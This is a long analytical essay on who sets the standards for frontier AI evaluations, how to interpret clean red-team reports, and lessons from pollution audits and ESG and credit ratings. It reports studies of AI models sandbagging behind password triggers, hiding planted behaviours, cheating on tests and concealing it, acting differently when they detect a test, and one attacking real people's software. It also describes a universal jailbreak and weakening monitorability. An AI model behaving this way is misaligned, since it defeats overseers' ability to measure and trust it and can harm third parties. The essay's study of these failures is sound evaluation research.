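| July 2026 | Reworded the threshold for automated AI research again | It had "proven difficult to operationalize" |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month that it first applied the security standard in question to its models. The February 2026 version went furthest. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause development.

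The July wording shows how much a definition can matter. Suppose AI research moves twice as fast with AI tools as it would without them, but the remaining problems have become twice as hard, so overall progress is no faster than before. The models have not crossed the threshold under the July wording, because Anthropic wants to detect an acceleration. Somebody who mainly wanted to know whether AI was doing much of the work could reasonably have set a different threshold.

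The consequences go beyond safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside review of the company's risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic writes the threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it, so it decides when outside review becomes compulsory. The one check on this is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company and can request a review at any time.

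None of this proves bad faith. Explaining its February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had found fixed thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic says it applied the stronger safeguards where it was unsure. A public body would have faced the same difficulties and would probably have revised its thresholds too, but it would have had to justify the revisions to somebody who could overrule them.

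Anthropic more or less agrees. It says in its policy that it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

OpenAI's recent record also points in both directions. In August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. It is uncomfortable to see a company revise its limits just as its products reach them. But on 1 September OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. An interested judge had ruled against itself. (The ruling also advertised how powerful Astra was, so the sacrifice was not total.)

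Legislators have so far tended to build on the companies' thresholds instead of replacing them. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for developers that violate their own. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice must also supply a framework, but it has to meet certain criteria. OpenAI (2026) kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the document it published to show how it complies with both sets of rules. Fining companies for breaking their own rules is better than not penalizing them at all, but it also gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to follow.

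### Who shapes the tests

Developers have less control over how evaluators run their tests, but they have begun to make requests. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to use Codex, its own coding agent, as a "common floor". It wants them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, not only through a stripped-down interface to the model.

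OpenAI has a good reason for asking, since a poor harness can hide a dangerous ability. On OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that used compaction, which preserves the important parts of earlier work during a long task. A test without compaction would have made the model look like a weaker attacker than it is. OpenAI calls this avoidable weakness a measurement failure. It also asks evaluators to disclose their harness and budget, and to check for problems such as evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested.

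Running Codex tends to raise the scores that trigger OpenAI's safeguards, so a company trying to hide danger would be unlikely to ask evaluators to use it. The request sets a minimum, and evaluators can add their own harnesses. OpenAI also praises METR for keeping its set-up fixed so that readers can compare models.

The worry is more reasonable when evaluators compare companies. OpenAI suggests Codex as one possible shared harness for testing coding agents from different developers. A model designed with Codex in mind may do better there than a rival's, and a high score in such a comparison helps sell the product. Evaluators can guard against this by running every model in several harnesses they chose in advance, which the playbook also recommends.

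The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has reported on how its members use outside evaluators. The report distinguishes confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own assessment, from robustness work, in which they apply their own methods. Outsiders may also supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Confirmation is useful because an outsider might notice that a test of dangerous biological skills really measures textbook knowledge, or find a mistake when repeating the developer's runs. But the reviewer works within the developer's framework, and can confirm that a model falls below a threshold without asking whether the threshold is too high.

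According to the Forum, developers engage evaluators at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. Developers themselves judge what is likely to be meaningful.

A fairly small group of people makes all these choices. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), in its survey of earlier research, describes evaluation as concentrated in well-resourced settings, with too few evaluators from the Global South. An evaluator in Lagos or Dhaka might rank a different risk first.

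So interested parties largely choose the thresholds but only partly choose the methods. METR decided to exclude reward hacking from GPT-5.4's score, and AISI chose the token budgets that moved its estimates from 2 hours to 14. The largest measured swings came from evaluators with no obvious reason to favor anyone. This suggests that independence alone won't produce agreement, and that developers' influence cannot explain every disagreement.

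### What an evaluator can show without a standard

Some findings don't depend on a pass mark. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cybersecurity content for every malicious request they tried. Anyone with the attack and the same version of the model can repeat it and see that the safeguards failed.

Similarly, if a developer writes in a system card that a model never completed a simulated break-in, but the logs contain three completed break-ins, an auditor can report the false statement without deciding how many would be too many.

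This is a good reply to the argument, but it works mainly when the evaluator has found a problem. An evaluator who has found no working attack still needs some standard for judging whether she tried hard enough and how much risk is acceptable.

People can agree that a test found a jailbreak and still dispute how serious it is. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests in the GPT-5.5 test, so the jailbreak was shown to work on the dangers that OpenAI had thought to include. A jailbreak that takes experts months to find is also less alarming than one that a novice finds in an afternoon. The developer cannot erase the finding, but if it also sets the threshold for acceptable risk, it can still conclude that the remaining risk is low enough.

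### When separate tests agree

The standard-setter would have little power if every reasonable test produced the same result. Rival tests sometimes agree. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon on its cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results on software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over about the same period. AISI and the commercial firm Irregular, each using its own private tasks, both found that larger budgets raised success rates substantially and that newer models made better use of the extra budget.

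Agreement like this is good evidence that the trend is real, and no developer could easily have arranged it. But AISI had adopted METR's kind of measure, so the two could share its faults. One may be the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.8 months to 3 months.

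Evaluators who agree about a trend can also disagree about a particular model. Two evaluators might both find that time horizons double every four or five months, but disagree about whether today's model exceeds eight hours. Evaluators also don't always come to agree over time, as the long-standing disagreement among ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct suggests.

AISI's suggestion to report a curve instead of a single score is more promising. The curve shows how performance changes with the budget, so readers can look at the budgets they think attackers will have. If the curve stays below the pass mark at every plausible budget, it doesn't matter who chose the budget. If it crosses the mark, readers can see the budget at which the verdict changes. However, the evaluator still chooses the tasks, and large budgets are expensive to test.

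### When an evaluator's measure becomes the common one

METR's time horizon is the clearest case of an outside evaluator setting a standard that others adopt. METR introduced it in March 2025, and no law or industry agreement required anyone to use it. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a post by the blogger foxphilip, describes METR's chart of time horizons as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large survey of research on AI's capabilities and risks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the chart, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". OpenAI and a government institute also rely on or recommend it.

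People seem to have adopted the measure because it was useful and easy to grasp, and because METR was open about it. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, and in March 2026 it announced that it had corrected a statistical mistake in its earlier estimates. The market argument is strongest here, because a small non-profit competed on quality and reputation, and governments and companies adopted its measure.

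It still leaves someone in charge of the standard. METR chooses the tasks, decides what counts as cheating and selects the people whose working times define an "hour". The tasks are mainly well-specified computer work, so a good score is little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The suite was also running out of difficult tasks by the summer of 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* pointed out that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours long or more, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The measure would therefore have been too unreliable for a law with a 20-hour pass mark.

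METR supplied a scale but did not say where on it danger begins, so its report on GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's threshold. METR concluded that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. Its measurements were too uncertain to support this conclusion, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions in response, but it warned readers not to mistake the exercise for robust formal oversight.

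METR was probably right about the model, and it was unusually frank about how it reached its conclusion. But OpenAI set the threshold and supplied some of the evidence. If OpenAI had set a lower threshold, METR could have done the same work just as honestly and reached the opposite conclusion.

### "Decides" or "constrains"

This argument overstates the standard-setter's control over results. OpenAI's threshold did not stop METR from reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested on the same harness and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. AISI's jailbreak would have worked whatever the pass mark. For findings like these, the standard-setter constrains the result without deciding it, by influencing which dangers evaluators look for and how seriously people take what they find.

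Whoever sets the standard does decide the result when a verdict is near the threshold, because changing the counting rule or the budget can reverse it. A developer also decides the result if it can move the threshold after seeing the score. Developers could give up that power without waiting for a public standard by publishing the threshold, the counting rule and the budget before the evaluator starts work. The threshold might still be too lenient, but nobody could have chosen it to fit the result.

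## What a clean red-team report shows, and how to test the testers

Red teams look for failures that nobody has thought of yet. Their work is the hardest kind of evaluation to standardise because a developer can't list those failures before a test begins, as it could with a threshold. When a red team reports that it found nothing serious, how much that should reassure readers depends on how hard the team looked and how skilled it is.

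### No failures in 300 attempts

Suppose a red team sends a new model 300 requests for help breaking into a computer network, and the model refuses all of them. A model that helped with one such request in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of refusing 300 in a row. The clean run therefore puts the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For any large number n of clean attempts, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. A model just under the 1% limit would still fail nearly 10,000 times in a million such requests. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the team would need about three million clean attempts.

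The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 requests are ten ideas, each reworded thirty times, and all rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The team has then made only ten independent attempts, and the failure rate among ideas of this sort could be as high as 26%. Automated red teaming makes this mistake easy, because rewording an old idea with a program takes almost no effort.

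The attempts also have to resemble real use, and attackers do not behave like a random sample of users. They keep trying until something works and may then share it, so a one-in-a-million failure can become common within days. For attackers, the time a skilled team needs to break the system is therefore more informative than a failure rate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that the time AISI's red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, although every system they tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. A team that stopped after an hour would have found a universal jailbreak in the older model but reported none in the newer one.

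### From a clean report to the chance of a flaw

Most readers want to know whether the model has a serious flaw. A clean report makes this less likely, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let b be the share of models that have a serious flaw, and d the evaluator's detection rate, meaning the share of such flaws that she finds. If she never raises a false alarm, then

chance of a flaw after a clean report = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)]

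Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. An evaluator who finds 70% of flaws will catch 140 of these models and miss 60. She will also correctly give clean reports to the 800 sound models. So 60 of her 860 clean reports will be wrong, and a model with a clean report has about a 7% chance of a serious flaw, down from 20% before the evaluation. An evaluator who finds only 30% of flaws will give 940 clean reports, of which 140, or about 15%, will be wrong.

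| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean report, if one model in five has one | If one model in two has one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 70% | 7% | 23% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% |

The two evaluators could write identical reports. A reader who doesn't know the evaluator's detection rate can't tell whether a report should lower their estimate of the risk by two-thirds or by a quarter.

False alarms also make a clean report less informative. If an evaluator flags sound models as often as flawed ones, the chance of a flaw stays at 20% after her clean report, however many flaws she catches. A second evaluator helps only if she misses different flaws. When two evaluators with 70% detection rates both give a clean report, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2% if their misses are independent, but stays at 7% if they always miss the same flaws.

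Nobody knows what share of frontier models have serious flaws, and guesses differ widely. It is easier to measure how often red teams detect such flaws, because an organiser can test the teams on models whose flaws it already knows.

### Exercises with planted flaws

Chemical and medical laboratories take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose contents it knows and checks their answers. An organiser could test AI evaluators similarly, by training a flaw into a model and asking them to find it.

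Anthropic ran an early exercise of this kind in 2025. Its researchers gave a model the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the automated scoring used to train it, and four teams investigated the model without knowing about this aim. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it requests. The result is encouraging for evaluators with that much access, but the exercise tested only one flaw. Even as a simple success rate, three out of four is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%.

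The testers did badly in a later exercise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, studied models that hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly in tests. The red team trained five models. Two underperformed unless the request contained a secret password. The other three did not hide their abilities, but the red team was allowed to give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers.

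A team of three or four testers had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and look inside the models for signs of deception. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accusing the three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

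In the exercise, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. This training also improved some of the sound models, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging. But an evaluator who only wants to measure a model's capability can use the technique without settling that question.

Exercises with human testers are slow, and an organiser cannot repeat one with testers who know the answer. *AuditBench* therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to confess. The agent questioned a model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

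With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best of the extra tools raised this to 58.0%. The model's training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If one model in five had a flaw and the agent raised no false alarms, a clean report would lower the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 11% for the easiest type, but only to 16% for the hardest.

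Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real evaluator who named ten possible flaws, nine of them imaginary, would not help her client much. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a newer one would probably do better. The gap between the types of model matters more than the exact percentages, because it means that an evaluator's detection rate varies with the kind of flaw and the way it is hidden.

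To measure any of these rates well, an organiser needs many flawed models. An evaluator who finds seven out of ten planted flaws has an estimated detection rate of 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%. If one model in five has a flaw, the chance that a model she reports as clean is flawed could be anywhere from under 2% to 14%. Finding 70 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between about 60% and 79%, and the remaining risk to between 5% and 9%. Taylor and colleagues had one team of testers and ten models, including those in a practice round, and say they can offer no statistical guarantees.

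### Planted and natural flaws

A detection rate measured on planted flaws, however precise, may overstate how often testers would find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they trained each behaviour into a model deliberately and narrowly, and that such training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. A flaw that emerges gradually during ordinary training may be spread across more of the model. Organisers can also plant only flaws they can describe, whereas a natural flaw may be one that nobody has named. Testers in these exercises also usually know that there is something to find.

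Jordan Taylor, lead author on the sandbagging study, personally thinks that testers today can usually find hidden goals designed into a model if the model is aware of them, but that they may be playing on "easy-mode" compared with what is coming. His own exercise shows that planted flaws can be hard to find too. The red team acted like a malicious developer and trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing, where a tester might have noticed. A model that had picked up the same habit by accident might have been easier to catch.

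So planted flaws are not always easier to find than natural ones, and an organiser should use several kinds. Real flaws would help most. A developer that discovers a serious flaw during training could save that version of the model and, before telling anyone, give it to outside evaluators as an ordinary job. Disguising the test would also help show how evaluators normally work, since they may work harder when they know they are being checked.

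The models in *AuditBench* kept whatever quirks they had before the researchers changed them, so an investigator could report a real problem that nobody had planted and get no credit for it. A fair organiser would check unexpected answers before marking them wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

A skilled evaluator can still miss a flaw if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose an evaluator would normally find 70% of serious flaws, but half of the flawed models detect the test and behave well throughout. She then finds only 35%, and her clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 14% instead of 7%. Giving her more money or independence would not bring that chance back down to 7%.

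Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by creating a situation in which the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. OpenAI reports that Apollo also read the model's written reasoning and found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. The model may be honest in general, or it may have answered honestly because it had worked out what the test was for.

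Earlier in 2026, Apollo had declined to draw a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. According to the developer's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing. But the model mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. A less scrupulous evaluator could have reported only that it found no egregious misalignment.

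Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acted in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning or restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the score in opposite directions. For instance, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

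A small experiment with a newer model fits this pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, which it did in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

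Models also react to who seems to be asking. Many agent harnesses put the user's email address where the model can read it, and models can identify some authors by their writing style. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues that Transluce published in August 2026, varied the apparent user and kept the task the same. When the user seemed to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations, models could report less confidence about their own behaviour, reason more often and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects were small on average and varied between models and individuals.

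A model might therefore be more willing to help with an attack when the user is a red teamer at a famous laboratory than when the user is a stranger, which could lead the red teamer to overestimate the danger. She can hide her email address, but her writing style is harder to disguise. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but that this is "no longer visible" in newer models.

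If models stop writing down their suspicions that they are being tested, evaluators will lose their main way of detecting those suspicions. Reading a model's reasoning is also how one AI system commonly monitors another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warned that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

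A figure like 96% shows how often the model thought about tests, but not how much this changed its behavior. The blogger cheema makes this complaint about Anthropic's system card for the same model in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Anthropic looked inside the model during its automated audits and found that awareness of a test appeared to influence a real choice in 43% of transcripts. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that estimate to know how far to discount a clean result.

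Evaluators should discount bad behaviour in a test less than good behaviour. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. This advice is sound because a model that can wrongly conclude this in a test can presumably do so in real use.

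One possible remedy is to watch models in real use. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, argued in Krywko's article that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that they are looking. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use don't help anticipate new problems. Both are right, because data from real use is a good check on whether test results carry over, but it arrives too late for a decision about release, and a sample will seldom include rare disasters. Most of the data is also available only to the developer. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its tests and real use, and Transluce is using its six weeks there to examine how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

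### Standardise the report, not the search

A standard should arguably leave auditors free to choose how they search. In *AuditBench*, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and tools for looking inside the model didn't help. With one of the other tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Auditors following a standard that prescribed either of the first two methods would probably have missed the flaw.

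Requiring auditors to use the tool with the best average would not have been safe either. On the hardest type of model, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than about two percentage points.

Ready-made tests can also narrow an investigator's attention. When the agent read summaries of conversations from a standard set of test scenarios, it questioned the model only about a third as often as before. In half of these runs, it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. The summaries helped it find some flaws it would otherwise have missed, but it also overlooked some it would normally have found. A compulsory checklist could easily affect human red teamers in the same way. Developers would also learn to pass a fixed list of attacks, and real attackers would not keep to the list.

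Red teams should still have to meet reporting standards. Besides the harness and budget, OpenAI wants standards to require every outside report to include the claim being tested, the tasks, the exact system, and how the evaluator checked that the result was valid. Evaluators would still be free to choose their methods. OpenAI admits that it has not worked out how outsiders should test for misalignment, where clean reports are hardest to interpret. A red team that found nothing should also say how many hours it spent, what expertise it had, which broad kinds of attack it tried, why it stopped, and what it would have counted as serious. Broad descriptions are enough and would give attackers little help.

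AISI has shown how to word such a result. It tested whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research unprompted, and neither did. AISI called this encouraging but not enough to conclude that models would never do so in real conditions, because the models might have recognised the test and AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios. After an earlier clean result on three other models, AISI warned that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. These warnings are honest and specific, but a reader can't turn them into a probability without a detection rate.

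Regular proficiency tests for evaluators would supply a public reference standard. The organiser would publish how many planted flaws each evaluator had found and how many sound models each had wrongly reported as flawed, and an accreditation body could then require a minimum score. The tests would be expensive because the organiser would have to keep training new flawed models as evaluators learnt to spot the old ones, but several evaluators could share each set of models if they all reported before anyone revealed the answers.

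The organiser would also have a good deal of power, because the choice of flaws affects which evaluators look skilled. In *AuditBench*, for example, some models agreed with users who were wrong, and others withheld information when users might harm animals. The agent found the excessive agreement in 41 of 64 runs when it had the summaries of standard scenarios, and in 17 when it didn't. It found the concern about animals in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without them. If an organiser had planted only one of these flaws, their verdict on the summaries would have depended on which one they chose. Publishing a separate score for each kind of flaw would reduce this power, and would let a developer worried about network intrusion choose a team that is good at finding it.

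## What audits with and without a public standard have achieved

Nobody yet runs regular proficiency tests for AI evaluators, and no frontier model has had to meet a public pass mark, so the evidence on what a standard can do comes mostly from other industries. Failed audit systems tend to have several faults at once, which makes it hard to tell whether a missing standard or bad incentives caused the failure. The most useful cases had only one of those two faults.

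### A clear limit and captured auditors

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must keep their air and water pollution below legal limits. Since 1996, those with the most potential to pollute have also had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor they choose and pay. The state pollution board recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its licence. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), even though the measurements and travel for a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

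*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the board on 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks of a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The legal limits were the same for both groups of plants, so any difference between the groups came from the new incentives.

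Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that had carried on as before. Auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 16% of readings as violations, when the true share was about 44%.

The auditors' particulate readings were also suspiciously alike. About 73% of them fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The clustering would not have proved fraud on its own, because plants might have been cleaning just enough to comply, or the government might have set the limit near what most plants already emitted. In either case, though, the back-checks would have clustered in the same range.

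The limit made auditors' dishonesty measurable, although it did not keep them honest and they could even use it to decide what number to write. Because the colleges could repeat each measurement by the same procedure, the researchers could count how often an auditor had reported a fail as a pass. If auditors had been free to choose their own pollutants and methods, they could have explained away almost any discrepancy.

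The new incentives cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central fund paid them, a difference that is hard to blame on a few crooked or incompetent firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system. 39% of auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

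Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water. A few very dirty plants in the unreformed group contributed to this figure, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. This is probably because plants responded to the level at which the board punished them, which was much higher than the legal limit. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit.

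The experiment cannot show which of the reforms mattered most, because the first three were introduced together. Accuracy pay started later, and reported pollution jumped immediately, so it probably helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depend on one another. For example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks. The Gujarat results therefore offer only limited support for paying AI evaluators from a common fund, unless the plan also includes back-checks.

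Back-checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can store the exact version of a model that the first evaluator tested, while a chimney's output changes from day to day. Gujarat had the advantage in other respects. It had 42 audit firms in the first year, colleges qualified to check them, and a regulator that had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Everyone also knew which pollutants to measure. In AI, a back-check could expose a fudged score on a network-intrusion test, but not a danger that the test had never covered.

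### Raters with no agreed standard

ESG ratings score companies on their environmental conduct, social conduct and governance. Investors pay for these ratings, so a company cannot shop for a lenient rater as a factory in Gujarat could. But the raters have no agreed standard.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores moved in perfect step, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, the correlation between raters is 0.99.

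An average of 0.54 may sound respectable, but suppose that a company passes if it scores in the top half. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that a company passed by one rater also passes with another is

1/2 + arcsin(0.54)/π ≈ 68%

A coin toss would give 50%, and a correlation of 0.99 would give about 95%. Nearly a third of the companies that one rater passed would fail with another.

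To find out why, the researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One rater counts lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Measurement | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Weight | Both measure lobbying and labour practices but differ on which matters more | 6% |

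The split depends partly on how the researchers grouped the indicators, though a grouping taken from an accounting standards body gave similar results. They also found a halo effect, in which a rater that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others.

If AI evaluators disagreed for the same reasons, most of their disagreement would remain even after they agreed on a list of dangers and their relative importance, until they also agreed on how to measure each danger. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, lets each evaluator choose how to measure them.

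AI evaluators should find it easier to agree than ESG raters do when the question is factual, such as whether a model took over a practice network. ESG raters judge corporate conduct partly by their own values. A verdict that a developer's safeguards are "adequate", or that its model is "aligned", seems closer to an ESG rating.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), who studied the disagreement among ESG ratings, argue that a standard rating would entrench an imperfect measure, make ratings easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better measures. They find that the existing scores contain useful information despite the noise. Their objection is serious for frontier AI, where a good test can become too easy within months, but it applies only to standardising the score. They saw benefits in harmonising what companies disclose. Developers could similarly give every evaluator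 the same model version, logs and documents, and let each decide how to score them.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Credit ratings from different agencies correlate far more closely than ESG ratings do, but a high correlation shows only that raters' scores move together. If two agencies both rated every bond five grades too high, the correlation between their ratings would still be 1.

Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to thousands of securities built from American home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that grade.

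A simplified security shows how careful raters could agree and still be badly wrong. It draws on 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and pays investors in full unless more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is less than one in ten million. Now suppose that there is a one-in-ten chance of a national housing slump, in which each mortgage has a 32% chance of default, and that the chance is otherwise 2%. The average is still 5%, but investors now lose money about one time in ten. Two agencies that both assumed independence would agree exactly, and a third that used their method to check them would confirm the result. (The real agencies allowed for some connection between defaults, but far too little.)

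A second credit rating did not help investors much in the market for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities assembled from pools of other debts, often including mortgage securities. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that AAA portions of CDOs rated by both of the rating agencies Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, although investors had paid extra for the second rating.

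Honest error was only part of the problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a single rating agency, in which the team that monitored existing CDO ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. So some people inside the agency understood the risk better than its published ratings suggested, much as the models of ratings shopping would predict. These cases don't show how much of the failure came from shared assumptions and how much from commercial pressure.

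The case of the rating agencies is probably the closest of the historical cases to frontier AI, because the agencies were rating how new products would hold up in a kind of disaster that was missing from their recent data. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake if they all assumed, for example, that a model's written reasoning shows what it is trying to do. Readers are more likely to spot a weak assumption if the evaluator publishes the assumptions behind a favourable report and shows how the result would change if each were wrong.

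### Inspectors for the auditors

American companies had detailed public accounting standards long before Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used a network of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services.

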